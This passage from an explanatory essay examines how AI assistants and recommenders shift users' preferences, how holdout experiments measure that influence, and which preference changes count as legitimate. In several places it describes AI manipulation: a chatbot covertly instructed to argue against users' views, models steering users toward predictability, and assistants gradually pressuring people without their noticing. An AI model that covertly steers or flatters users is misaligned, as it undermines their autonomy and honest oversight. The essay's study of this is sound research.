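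A habit can also grow without being rewarded. Nie and colleagues removed all emojis from the text that the reward model scored, but the average number of emojis per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They attribute this to the model copying the style of earlier turns in the conversation. A developer who saw the rise might wrongly conclude that users had asked for emojis.

After thumbs-up was removed from the direct target, the system's purpose was still to increase engagement. Annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were, and Meta compared versions by how much people used them over seven days. Seven of the eight versions released after launch increased use. A week is too short to show whether people were having better conversations or forming a habit they would later regret.

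### Whether talking to an AI changes people

The next question is whether people's preferences actually change after they use an AI system. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, recruited 1,951 people for three studies of emotional support. The first was a survey of 250 people, with no conversation. In the other two, people recalled an emotional experience and said whether they would rather share it with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then assigned them a partner, mostly at random, for a five-minute text conversation.

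Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to an AI said they would choose one next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a stranger. The difference appeared whether people had originally wanted an AI or a human. So the conversation affected what people said they would choose.

It is less clear that talking to the AI caused most of the gap. The group sizes in the paper imply that about 68% of those who talked to an AI had chosen one beforehand, so the share choosing AI hardly rose in that group. Among those who talked to a stranger, the share fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Much of the gap may therefore come from pleasant experiences with strangers, whom people found less judgmental than they had expected. The studies can't settle this, because the question after the conversation differed slightly from the one before, and there was no comparison group that had no conversation.

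Shi and colleagues also worked with OpenAI on a longer study, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The share who would choose an AI to discuss personal issues with rose from 25.4% to 31.9%, while the share who would choose a human fell from 82.1% to 76.5% (people could choose both). Everyone in the study used AI, so these figures alone don't show what would have happened without it. However, the researchers randomly assigned people to different topics.

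| Topic of the daily conversations | Would choose AI, start to end | Would choose a human, start to end |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% to 43.2% | 82.6% to 72.3% |
| Any topic | 24.9% to 34.4% | 80.5% to 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% to 19.0% | 83.1% to 81.6% |

Daily use alone can't explain the shift, since people who kept to non-personal topics barely changed. One weakness of the comparison is that the groups already differed at the start by more than random assignment usually produces, perhaps because only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled remained in the analysis. Still, the difference between the personal and non-personal groups persisted after Shi and colleagues adjusted for starting preferences.

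Political opinions moved much less in ordinary use. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), 3,160 people used a chatbot that the researchers had built. After a four-week introduction, one group spent eight weeks with a version that had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version during those eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

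| | Change on the opinion scale | Change in support for a monthly payment of $1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 point (95% interval −1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 points (95% interval 16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect was small partly because the subject rarely came up. The chatbot raised it in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never encountered it, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings heard the argument more than twice as often as those with few, but their opinions moved no further. Weekly surveys showed no sign of the effect building up.

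People whose chatbot argued covertly also rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. In a separate check, a publicly available reward model scored the covert replies higher than openly persuasive replies to the same messages. Training on users' ratings might therefore discourage the kind of conversation that changed opinions most.

The experiment doesn't rule out stronger influence from an adaptive alignment loop. The researchers chose one opinion to change and gave the chatbot cautious instructions, and the chatbot didn't learn from experience which arguments worked. An adaptive loop could find more effective methods or influence people in ways they enjoy.

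### Lasting change and learning about a product

The 21-point result comes from questions that people answered immediately after the conversation, so the effect may have faded within days. A smaller experiment by Velez and colleagues provides better evidence of lasting change. During the introductory weeks, they paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which argued in favour of it to some people and gave others a balanced view. Those who heard the favourable case were more positive about social media than the others by 0.168 standard deviations. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of its original size.

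The effect of the covert argument about basic income may have faded faster. It was 0.099 standard deviations among people who had a chance to discuss the subject in the day before the final survey, and 0.059 among those who had one in the week before. This evidence is only suggestive, because people's own behaviour determined which group they were in.

Shi and colleagues asked about future choices immediately after the five-minute conversations and again at the end of the 28-day study, but didn't follow up later in either case. The 28-day result shows that the shift isn't limited to the minutes after a first conversation. However, people only said what they would choose, and the researchers didn't track whom they later turned to.

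People may also have shifted towards AI because they learned that it was useful. After talking to an AI, they rated its emotional support much higher than they had expected to. Those who had wanted a human now rated it about as highly as people who had wanted an AI did beforehand. Someone can want the same kind of support as before but choose an AI more often after finding that it can provide that support. This would also explain why the non-personal group didn't change, since they had no chance to find out how ChatGPT handles personal problems. Learning is a weaker explanation for the fall in the share choosing a human, because people could choose both. They may have felt they no longer needed a human once the AI was good enough, or they may have come to want human company less.

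This kind of learning can last as long as any change of taste, and it changes the preference state, which includes beliefs. Carroll and colleagues think that a change in belief generally shouldn't count as a change in what someone wants, but they note that current methods of learning from feedback can't reliably separate the two. Even if they could, the developer would still have to decide how to treat false beliefs, because a user who believes a false report of a successful booking has also "learned" that the assistant is useful. Carroll and colleagues suggest that a developer could score each answer as the user would rate it if their beliefs were correct, but the developer would then have to decide which beliefs are correct.

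## Experiments that reveal the system's own influence

To measure an assistant's influence, a developer has to compare how users' preferences developed with how they would have developed without the assistant or with a different version of it. The comparison without an assistant shows how preferences evolve naturally. If an old and a new version accustom people equally to long replies, comparing the two shows no effect, although both have changed their users.

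### Why before-and-after data cannot show influence

Suppose the share of users choosing the detailed answer falls from 70% to 55% in the six months after an update. The update may have caused the whole fall, or none of it if users would have lost interest in detail anyway. It may even have slowed the fall, if the share would otherwise have dropped to 50%. The records are consistent with all three explanations because they cover only what happened with the update in place.

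Comparing heavy users with light users reveals little about an assistant's influence, because people choose how much to use it. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of someone who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, or the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. The paper cites a four-week chatbot trial in which researchers assigned people to different kinds of conversation and found no significant effect on the outcomes they measured. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but the researchers hadn't assigned the amount of use, so the trial can't show that heavier use was the cause.

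A developer could also record what the system predicted about each user, but *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) shows that recorded predictions are not, in general, enough to identify the effect of the predictions. If an assistant gives detailed answers to users who are predicted to like them, those users will choose detail more often than other users the next month, whether or not the answers influenced them. Recorded predictions are enough in some cases, such as when the system makes its predictions partly at random.

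### A worked holdout comparison

A holdout group is a randomly chosen set of people who don't get the system, or who get an unchanged version. Random selection makes the holdout group and everyone else alike on average at the start, even in ways nobody measured. A busy season or a rival product then affects both groups equally.

Suppose 1,000 people get the update and 1,000 keep the old version:

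| Group | Chose detail before | Chose detail after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed to the update | 70% | 55% | −15 points |
| Holdout | 70% | 65% | −5 points |

The estimated effect of the update is −15 − (−5) = −10 points. The other 5 points would have happened with the old version too.

The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves such an estimate, depends on who answers. If a fresh sample of 1,000 people answers for each group each time, all independently and once each, it is

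√( (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.55 × 0.45 + 0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 1,000 ) = 0.030

or 3.0 points. The 95% interval for the effect then runs from about 4 to 16 points. If the same people answer both times and their two answers correlate at 0.5, the standard error is 2.1 points and the interval runs from about 6 to 14. An effect of 2 points would need 25 times as many people for the same relative precision.

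The holdout group can be much smaller than the exposed group. If 99,000 people got the update and 1,000 didn't, comparing only the final shares would give a standard error of 1.5 points, almost all of it from the holdout group.

Both groups should judge the same saved pair of answers, not the answers they currently get. The estimate is an average, so an update that makes half of users like detail more and the other half like it less could appear to have no effect.

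Large companies already run such experiments. *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026) analyses one on 8,559,252 Netflix subscribers, in which a control group kept the earlier version of the recommender for 60 days while the rest received improvements.

### Spillover, dropout and delay

Spillover occurs when the system affects people in the holdout group. They may work with exposed users, read text that the assistant wrote, or use a competitor's product. If spillover caused 3 of the holdout group's 5 points and natural evolution only 2, the true effect is 13 points, not 10. Assigning whole workplaces instead of individuals reduces spillover but makes the estimate noisier, because colleagues tend to give similar answers. With 20 people per workplace and a correlation of 0.05 between colleagues' answers, the standard error rises from 2.2 points to 3.0.

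Exposed users can also influence the holdout group through the system. If the developer trains one model on everyone's feedback, the exposed users' feedback changes the version that the holdout group gets, so the developer has to freeze that version.

An experiment on one of China's largest short-video platforms shows how a temporary intervention can retrain the system. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) describes a campaign in which 28 celebrities recorded videos telling viewers to go to sleep. For about a week in 2022, the platform made these videos more likely to appear between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. Late-night use in this group rose by 14.75%, and use stayed higher for weeks after the campaign ended. Luo and colleagues think the users already liked celebrity content and the recommender, which had been showing them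 too little of it, learned this from their reactions. A developer who saw only the lasting difference in use could mistake a change in the feed for a change in the users' preferences. Freezing the recommender for some of the exposed users after the campaign would help separate the two.

The assignment was also imperfect, since only 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder and 2.3% of the control group also received one. Comparing whole groups is still fair, but it dilutes the effect of seeing a reminder. The usual correction divides the difference in outcomes by the difference in the share of each group exposed. If 90% of the exposed group in the worked example used the update and 10% of the holdout group also used it, the effect on those whose use depended on the assignment would be 10/0.80 = 12.5 points. This assumes that assignment affects the outcome only through use of the update.

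Dropout can distort the estimate more than chance does. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 exposed people stop using the assistant and don't answer the final question, and 55% of the remaining 800 choose detail. The true share for all 1,000 could be anywhere from 44%, if none of the 200 would have chosen detail, to 64%, if all of them would have. With 65% of the holdout group choosing detail, the effect could be anything from 1 to 21 points. The developer should therefore keep surveying everyone, including people who have stopped using the assistant, and count them in the group they were randomly assigned to.

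Some effects also take months to appear. A developer who tests early misses them, but waiting gives people more time to drop out and the groups more time to mix. Measuring at several points shows whether the difference between the groups is growing or fading, and measuring again after exposure ends shows whether it lasts.

### Withholding a system or varying it

Keeping a holdout group of 1,000 people on last year's writing style does them little harm, but withholding a version that gives safer medical advice could hurt them. A developer can instead release an update in stages and use the people still waiting as the holdout group, though the comparison ends when the last of them gets the update.

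Researchers can also give everyone a working system and vary it at random. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes a five-week Netflix experiment with eight groups of about a million users each. Each group saw more of one category, such as films or unscripted shows, in place of other titles. An assistant could similarly vary the length of its answers within a range that most people find acceptable. This would measure how answer length influences people, but not how having an assistant influences them.

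An experiment that tests whether a system changes people may itself change them, which raises ethical questions. Asking for consent respects the participants, but people who know about the experiment may respond differently. Following them for months also requires sensitive records. Li and colleagues recommend collecting as little data as possible, with consent, and limiting how long the developer keeps it.

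The number of people needed depends on the size of the effect. Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026), in *Actions Have Consequences*, study a test that assigns a system's predictions by coin flip and compares the outcomes. For two groups with outcome shares a and b, and a 5% significance level, they estimate the minimum number per group as

N = 3.841 × ( 2(a + b) − (a + b)² ) / ( 2(a − b)² )

For shares of 65% and 55%, this gives about 185 people per group. At that size, the expected result only just reaches the threshold, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 370 people per group. For shares of 56% and 55%, the formula gives about 19,000 per group. When the effect is too small to detect with the number of people available, Gower-Winter and Krempl say the setting lies in a region of indistinguishability.

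They tried the test on data from a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random. Position affected clicks in the men's data but not detectably in the women's. The effect in the men's data was so small that the test detected it in only 52% of samples of 100,000. These clicks show a response to the layout, not a lasting change in taste, which would probably be harder to measure.

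Gower-Winter and Krempl conclude that deploying a model may be inappropriate if an effect is subtle, the experiment needed to find it would be unethical or too expensive, and no other method can detect it. This standard is demanding for a chat assistant but reasonable for a system that advises vulnerable people.

### Models that change the data they predict

Researchers call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives two hospital examples. A prediction that a patient will die may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, which makes the prediction come true. A prediction that a patient will soon be readmitted may lead to extra care that prevents the readmission.

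Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, turned this idea into a theory of machine learning. They write D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with settings θ. (In this literature θ describes the model, not a person's preference state.) To retrain, a developer fits new settings to the data the last model produced, deploys them, collects new data and repeats. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model.

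A stable model need not be the best one. Suppose people get used to whatever style an assistant has. After months of long answers, 60% prefer long ones, and after months of short answers, 80% prefer short ones. An assistant that starts with long answers will keep giving them, because most of the votes favour them. Switching would eventually satisfy 80% of users instead of 60%, but the votes from the long-answer period don't show this. *Performative Prediction*, a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), compares stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

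Perdomo and colleagues show the difference with a biased coin, which translates easily to an assistant. Suppose that without any influence, 70% of newcomers prefer detail. The assistant predicts a share of 50% + θ and tailors its answers accordingly, which changes the actual share to 70% + 0.2θ. (For experienced users, who start at 30%, everything is the mirror image.)

| Round | Predicted share | Actual share after deployment |
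|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 74% |
| 2 | 74% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable point | 75% | 75% |

At the stable point, the prediction matches the actual share. But a model that predicted 83.3% would push the actual share to 76.7% and have a lower average squared error on individual choices (0.183 instead of 0.188), because it would make users more alike and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning. In this theory, the "best" model is the one with the smallest prediction error after deployment, and that model may be worse for users than the stable one.

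In the example, each round cuts the distance to the stable point to a fifth. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges in this way whenever the factor

c = (how strongly the data respond to the model) × (how strongly training responds to the data) / (how sharply the error rises away from the best fit)

is below 1, provided the error function is smooth enough and curves upward everywhere. Without these conditions, retraining may never settle.

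*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that systems that turn a prediction into a yes-or-no decision may have no stable point. Suppose users tire of whatever they get, so that 60% prefer long answers after a period of short ones and 60% prefer short answers after a period of long ones. An assistant that always gives everyone the majority's choice will switch back and forth forever, and the developer will see repeated drift with no outside cause. A random mixture of models can still be stable. If half the users get each style, preferences split evenly overall, and the developer has no reason to change the mixture.

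The basic theory also assumes that the same model always produces the same data, regardless of which models people used before it. But people remember past interactions, so their preferences may not return to what they were last year even if last year's assistant is restored.

### Adding change from outside

In practice, the system and the outside world change the data together. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent this as a mixture:

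Dₜ(θ) = (1 − αₜ) D(θ) + αₜ Pₜ

Here Dₜ(θ) is the distribution of the data at time t. D(θ) is the part that responds to the model, Pₜ is the part that changes for outside reasons, and αₜ is the share of the outside part, between 0 and 1. When αₜ = 0, the setup is that of the original theory, and when αₜ = 1, the model has no influence on the data.

Since Pₜ can move, so can the stable point. Lee and Zrnic therefore add up, over all rounds, how much larger the retrained model's error is than that of the stable model at the time. They prove that this total is at most

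L / (1 − γ) × (initial distance from the stable point + total movement of the stable point)

where L limits how fast the error changes with the settings, and γ is the factor c from above multiplied by 1 minus the smallest αₜ. The result requires γ to be below 1. If c is 1.25, the original theory gives no guarantee, but if at least 40% of the data always come from outside, γ is 0.75 and the guarantee holds. The outside data act as an anchor, provided they don't move too much themselves.

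So retraining keeps up when the outside world changes slowly. If the stable point moves by 1 unit per round and γ is 0.2, the model ends up at most 1.25 units behind. If γ is 0.8, it can end up 5 units behind. Simulations based on credit records agreed with the theory. When the outside part changed at random, retraining did better if that part's share shrank quickly, but when the outside part was fixed, retraining did better if its share stayed large.

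A model close to the stable point is not necessarily the best model. Lee and Zrnic analyse algorithms that search for the best model by deploying slightly altered models, for example one for each half of the population, and moving towards the one with the lower error. This requires a deliberate experiment in every round.

The formula assumes that the data are a mixture but doesn't identify the parts. Suppose 55% of users choose detail. The outside part could be 20% of the data, with 75% choosing detail there and 50% in the part that responds to the model (0.2 × 75 + 0.8 × 50 = 55). Or the outside part could be 80% of the data, with 50% choosing detail there and 75% in the part that responds to the model (0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 75 = 55). The system can influence 80% of the data in the first case and 20% in the second.

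A holdout comparison gets around part of this problem. If two random groups use models θ₁ and θ₂ at the same time, without spillover, the outside part is the same for both and cancels out:

difference between the groups = (1 − αₜ) × (D(θ₁) − D(θ₂))

The 10-point difference in the worked example estimates this whole product. It could come from a 10-point response in all the data or a 20-point response in half of it, but the update's total effect is 10 points either way.

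### CheckerBoard detection

Gower-Winter and colleagues designed CheckerBoard detection for data streams in which predictions may make similar cases more or less common in the future. For example, if a bank approves a certain kind of loan application, more people may send in similar ones. The method has three steps.

1. **Assign predictions by a pattern.** A simple rule replaces the trained model. It divides the range of one feature into blocks and gives neighbouring blocks opposite labels, like the squares of a checkerboard. After a set number of cases, called a trial, it swaps the labels.
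2. **Measure density changes.** For each trial and each true class, the method compares the first and last cases and calculates how much more or less common correctly labelled cases have become. It does the same for wrongly labelled ones.
3. **Compare the groups.** A statistical test checks whether the changes for correctly labelled cases differ from those for wrongly labelled ones. If they do, the method reports that the predictions are influencing the stream.

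Swapping the labels separates the system's influence from outside change. An outside change would make cases with high values more common whichever label they get. If they become more common only when they get a particular label, the label is probably the cause.

Each simulation run had 100,000 cases, usually divided into trials of 1,000, and the method compared the first and last 100 cases of each trial. Gower-Winter and colleagues repeated each setting 50 times and used a significance level of 0.01. The method detected influence in nearly every run when the influence was strong, but less often when it was weak or the trials were short.

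When the predictions had no influence, the method still reported influence in 0 to 20% of runs, depending on the setting. At a significance level of 0.01, the rate should be about 1%, or 2% if an alarm from either of two classes counts as a detection. A rate of 20% means 10 false detections in 50 runs, far more than chance would produce at that level. Gower-Winter and colleagues describe the rates as low, but a developer couldn't assume that a detection had only a 1% chance of being false.

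The method also worked poorly alongside a live model. The detection rate fell from 100% to 58% when a simple classifier that influenced the stream handled a quarter of the cases, and to 4% when it handled half. The classifier quickly pushed the stream to a stable state, where the drift stopped. A stream without drift can therefore be one that the system has already finished changing, so the test has to come early. Drift from outside causes was a problem mainly when sudden changes came faster than the trials, though a cluster of cases that happens to move between blocks during a trial can also produce a wrong result.

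CheckerBoard would have to be redesigned to study human preferences, because it measures which cases arrive, while a developer needs to know how people judge answers. The pattern would have to assign answer styles instead of labels, and the outcome would be users' choices on saved pairs of answers. There is also no "correct" style to compare with a user's preference if the style can change that preference.

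Swapping styles would also carry effects over from one trial to the next, because a user who has become used to long answers doesn't forget them when a new trial starts. Long breaks between trials would help, but it is simpler to give different people different styles and keep each person's style fixed, which is a holdout design again. Trials would have to last weeks, not 1,000 cases, and should not line up with weekends or holidays. The developer should also measure the false detection rate by running the whole procedure on groups that all get the same assistant.

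Finally, the pattern requires deliberately getting some cases wrong, which with people means giving some of them answers the developer expects them to like less.

### Estimating natural evolution from logs

A developer without a holdout group may still have years of records. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), an early proposal, used such records to simulate how preferences would develop under a different system.

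Carroll and colleagues trained a model on logs of what people saw and what they chose. The model infers the preferences behind the choices and learns how they change after each item. A developer can then use it to simulate how users' preferences would change under a new recommender. To approximate how preferences would evolve naturally, Carroll and colleagues simulated a recommender that picks items at random, since random selection doesn't optimize for anything.

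They then trained a recommender to maximise

value to current preferences + ν₁ × value to initial preferences + ν₂ × value to natural preferences

where ν₁ and ν₂ set the strength of the penalty for moving users away from those two baselines. Take Bob again, whose rating of conspiracy theories goes from −100 to +100 once they convert him. With both weights at 1, and assuming that he would never have become a believer by himself, showing them to the converted Bob scores 100 − 100 − 100 = −100. Converting him no longer pays.

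The table compares recommenders trained for long-term engagement, with and without the penalty. Both were trained and tested on simulated users whose behaviour was fully known.

| Average total value of the chosen items | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| To users' current preferences (engagement) | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| To their initial preferences | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| To their natural preferences | −1.09 | 4.57 |
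| Sum | 6.33 | 16.05 |

The penalty reduced engagement by about 30%, but users got items that their earlier and uninfluenced selves would also have valued. The higher sum is not independent evidence of success, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise it.

When the recommenders instead trained on the user model learned from logs, the penalty raised the sum from 3.36 to 15.52, an even larger improvement. The learned model ranked the two recommenders correctly, but it scored the unpenalised one at 7.17, more than twice the true 3.36, and so badly underestimated how much that recommender had shifted users' preferences.

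These estimates depend on an assumed rule for how preferences lead to choices. If people choose less consistently than the Bradley-Terry formula assumes, a 70% share could come from a reward difference twice as large as the formula gives. A later fall to 55% could mean that their preferences changed or that they started clicking more carelessly. Carroll and colleagues found that the estimates held up well under one incorrect choice rule, but real users could depart from the assumed rule in many other ways. The researchers also designed the simulation so that influencing users would benefit the recommender, so the results don't show how often real recommenders influence users.

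The random recommender is a questionable baseline too. A random feed may show people things they would never have looked for, and random answers from an assistant would make no sense. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) leaves the choice of baseline open, and in some contexts the baseline could be a system that intervenes as little as possible. The paper proposes measuring how far preferences under the actual system diverge from those under the baseline, adding up the differences over time and limiting the total. If the two differ by 2 points in the first month, 5 in the second and 10 in the third, the total is 17. A small difference that lasts for years can therefore count as much as a large one that soon disappears.

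Logs and holdout groups work better together. A simulation built from the logs can cover versions that nobody has released, and a small holdout group can check the simulation's accuracy. If the user model predicts that preferences would have fallen by 1 point under the old version, but the holdout group's preferences fall by 5, the developer should correct the model before using it to set a penalty.

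## When a changed preference should guide the system

Suppose a holdout comparison shows that an assistant caused 10 points of a 15-point fall in users' preference for detailed answers, and that the other 5 would have happened anyway. The developer can't assume that it should follow the 5 points and reverse the 10. The assistant may have caused its share by teaching people the background they used to need, as a good tutor would. The other 5 points may come from a misleading advertising campaign, or from job cuts that left people too busy to read, though even those changes would be genuine if they lasted.

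A change can also last even if nobody should welcome it. In the experiment behind *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), chatbots made people's moral judgments stricter or more lenient depending on which group they were in, and the changes persisted after the conversations ended.

### Two cases with the same structure

Carroll and colleagues argue that even a complete model of how a person's preferences change may not show which preferences should count. They describe Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. Her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While she is tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. A workout energises her, and she then rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. When energised, she even wants the trainer to nudge her at times when she will be tired and object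 to it.

Diana's case has the same actions, the same ratings and the same effects of actions on ratings as that of Bob, whom a system could turn into a believer in conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to leave Bob alone but nudge Diana. Any rule that uses only this formal structure must treat them alike, so it will get at least one of them wrong.

Carroll and colleagues aren't certain about nudging Diana, which may be paternalistic because she may just need a rest. They assume the opposite verdicts only for the sake of argument. But a clearer case could replace hers, such as a patient who dreads therapy and is later grateful for it.

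The objection that the formal description leaves too much out is harder to answer. The model omits the facts that conspiracy theories are mostly false and that Diana may have hired the trainer for evenings like this one. Including them would give the two cases different structures. Carroll and colleagues reply that a developer can't record everything that matters, and that methods for learning rewards could easily produce the same numbers for two such cases. This reply is convincing for a developer who has only clicks and ratings. It leaves open how much a few more facts would help, and criteria for legitimate change are in effect proposals about which facts to collect.

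### Eight rules for whose judgment counts

When the best policy differs between a person's possible preference states, the developer has to decide which states' ratings count towards the total that the system maximises. Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for this choice. In one of their test cases, taken from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a character called Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. His assistant could motivate him to become one, but he would then hate the life.

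The table shows what the best policy under each rule would do if Bob starts as his ordinary self, Diana starts tired, and the system acts for at least three steps.

| Rule | Whose judgment counts | Bob and Diana | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person at each step | Influence both | Leave him alone |
| Final | The person at the end, for every step | Influence both | Push him to write until the last step |
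| Initial | The person at the start, for every step | Leave both alone | Push him to write |
| Natural-shift | The person as they would have been without the system | Leave both alone | Push him to write |
| Constrained | The person at each step, but preferences must develop as they would have without the system | Leave both alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | The person now, for the next step only | Leave both alone | Push him to write |
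| Privileged | One state that the developer chooses | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every state the person could reach, each with a veto | Leave both alone | Leave him alone |

Only the privileged rule can treat Bob and Diana differently. For that to happen, the developer has to choose ordinary Bob and energised Diana, and so has to decide both cases before applying the rule.

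The real-time rule gives a system a reason to influence people whenever their later ratings will make up for their first objections. The final rule goes further by ignoring those objections. Bob the believer rates every step at +100, including the one that converted him, so even a system that plans only one step ahead has a reason to convert him. Carroll and colleagues think standard RLHF resembles this rule. Annotators judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them.

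The initial rule seems safer, because the system gets no credit for pleasing a changed person. Its main failure is lock-in. If a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, it will keep encouraging them, even if he was about to question them himself. Likewise, if Bob already believes conspiracy theories when the system learns his preferences and he later stops believing them, the best policy under this rule is to convert him back. Learning his preferences again every few months may not help, since a locked-in Bob will ask for more conspiracy theories. The rule doesn't prevent influence either, as Derek ends up in a life he hates because his earlier self rated it so highly.

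The natural-shift rule lets preferences develop only as they would have without the system. If a user had a 30% chance of coming to prefer brief answers by next year anyway, the version of the user who prefers them gets 30% of the weight in next year's ratings. The developer would have to estimate such chances, perhaps from a holdout group. Even with perfect estimates, the rule would preserve any problems with how preferences would have changed naturally. If job cuts were going to leave people too busy to read, the assistant would adapt to that. Charlie would get only help he would have come to want without the system.

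The constrained rule forbids any policy that makes preferences develop differently from how they would have without the system. This rules out any influence on preferences, but it often leaves doing nothing as the only option. A tutor could hardly work under this rule, because understanding a subject changes what students want.

A myopic system can't plan to change a user's preferences gradually. But it will still choose a misleading headline if that gets the next click, and it can't offer help that is unpleasant at first.

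An attractive choice for the privileged rule is an idealised version of the person. Eliezer Yudkowsky's "coherent extrapolated volition" is what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster" and were more the people they wished to be. Carroll and colleagues object that nobody can reach such a state, so nobody can give feedback from it. Inferring the idealised person's preferences from ordinary feedback would require an accurate model of all the ways people misjudge what they want. Such a model cannot in general be learned from behaviour, so in practice the developer would be choosing which version of the person the system serves.

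ParetoUD is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. The letters UD stand for "unambiguous desirability", which requires that for every preference state θ the person could reach,

total reward of the policy, as θ rates it ≥ total reward of inaction, as θ rates it

The developer picks a passing policy that is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other passing policy is better for one state without being worse for another. The test allows some influence. For example, a course passes if a student would rate it at 1 now and at 8 after taking it, and would rate having no course at 0 both times. If the course looks tedious and the student now rates it at −1, it fails, no matter how highly the student would rate it later.

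Every state that some policy could produce has a veto, even if the policy under consideration would never produce it. Bob the believer could therefore block a policy of showing Bob accurate news, even though nobody has converted him. A more persuasive system can produce more states, so it faces more vetoes, and inaction may be the only policy left. Carroll and colleagues say that this may be a reason to ask whether anyone should build the system. *Constructive Alignment* criticises the rule as too conservative because it would probably recommend inaction in many real situations.

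### Tests of a legitimate change

Another approach is to judge the change instead of choosing which self to obey. Nora Ammann argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that some value changes are legitimate and others aren't, and that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. Philosophers and AI researchers have suggested several ways to tell the two apart.

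One test is whether the person endorses the change on reflection. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, the philosopher Martha Nussbaum describes women in Andhra Pradesh, India, who were severely malnourished and had no reliable supply of clean water, but didn't think of their conditions as unhealthy. After a government programme to raise awareness, they started protesting to local officials and asking for clean water, electricity and a health visitor. They were much more discontented than before, yet they were happy with the improvements and wouldn't have gone back. The change passes the test, although a system trained to keep complaints low would have avoided causing it.

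A thumbs-up is weak evidence of this kind of endorsement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude, looking for ones that could distort someone's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. But in a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average. Some people who had sent messages the assistant wrote for them later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues note that the high ratings could also reflect a stable wish to let someone else decide, which isn't necessarily harmful.

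Another test is how the change came about. Ammann focuses on how far the person directed the process and whether they could slow, stop or redirect it. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone deciding whether to support a project that would clear a forest. The person thinks the forest matters, but an assistant gradually pressures them, without their noticing, into the view that economic needs should come first. This change fails the test even if every fact in the conversation is correct. It would pass if the person had asked for the best arguments on both sides and reached the same conclusion.

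Many real cases fall between these two. Nobody forces people to keep watching a recommended feed, but its design may make stopping difficult. The test is also little help with education, where students often can't direct the process because they don't yet know the subject.

A third approach is to check whether the person's earlier self would have accepted the process that changed the preference, rather than the result. Charlie, who endorses his unhealthy patterns of thought, would reject the conclusion that they are harming him. But he might still agree to see a therapist who will question them, and if he did, a resulting change of mind would pass this test. Bob's conversion fails it because ordinary Bob wanted the system never to show him conspiracy theories.

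Whether people would agree in advance to a process that changes their preferences depends heavily on how someone describes it. The women in Andhra Pradesh might have agreed to attend meetings about health, but they could hardly have agreed to see their lives as unjust, since they didn't yet have that idea. Almost anyone might accept a line in the terms of service saying that an assistant "may affect your preferences", but agreement means more if the person knows what methods the system will use, what subjects it will cover and how to stop it.

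The remaining test is whether people merely adapted to poor options. In *Sour grapes* (2016, first published in 1983), Jon Elster discusses the fable of a fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox's opinion can't justify keeping the grapes from him, because he calls them sour only because he can't have them. Elster calls such preferences adaptive. According to LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*, he thinks people adjust unconsciously, in reaction to the pain of wanting something out of reach.

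Suppose a company gives long answers only to paying customers, and the other users gradually come to say they prefer short ones. The company can't use that preference to defend the restriction. Elster thinks changes due to learning are usually hard to reverse, while adaptive preferences change back when the options do. So the company could test the preference by offering long answers to a random group of non-paying users for a few months. If they start choosing long answers again, their preference for short ones was probably adaptive.

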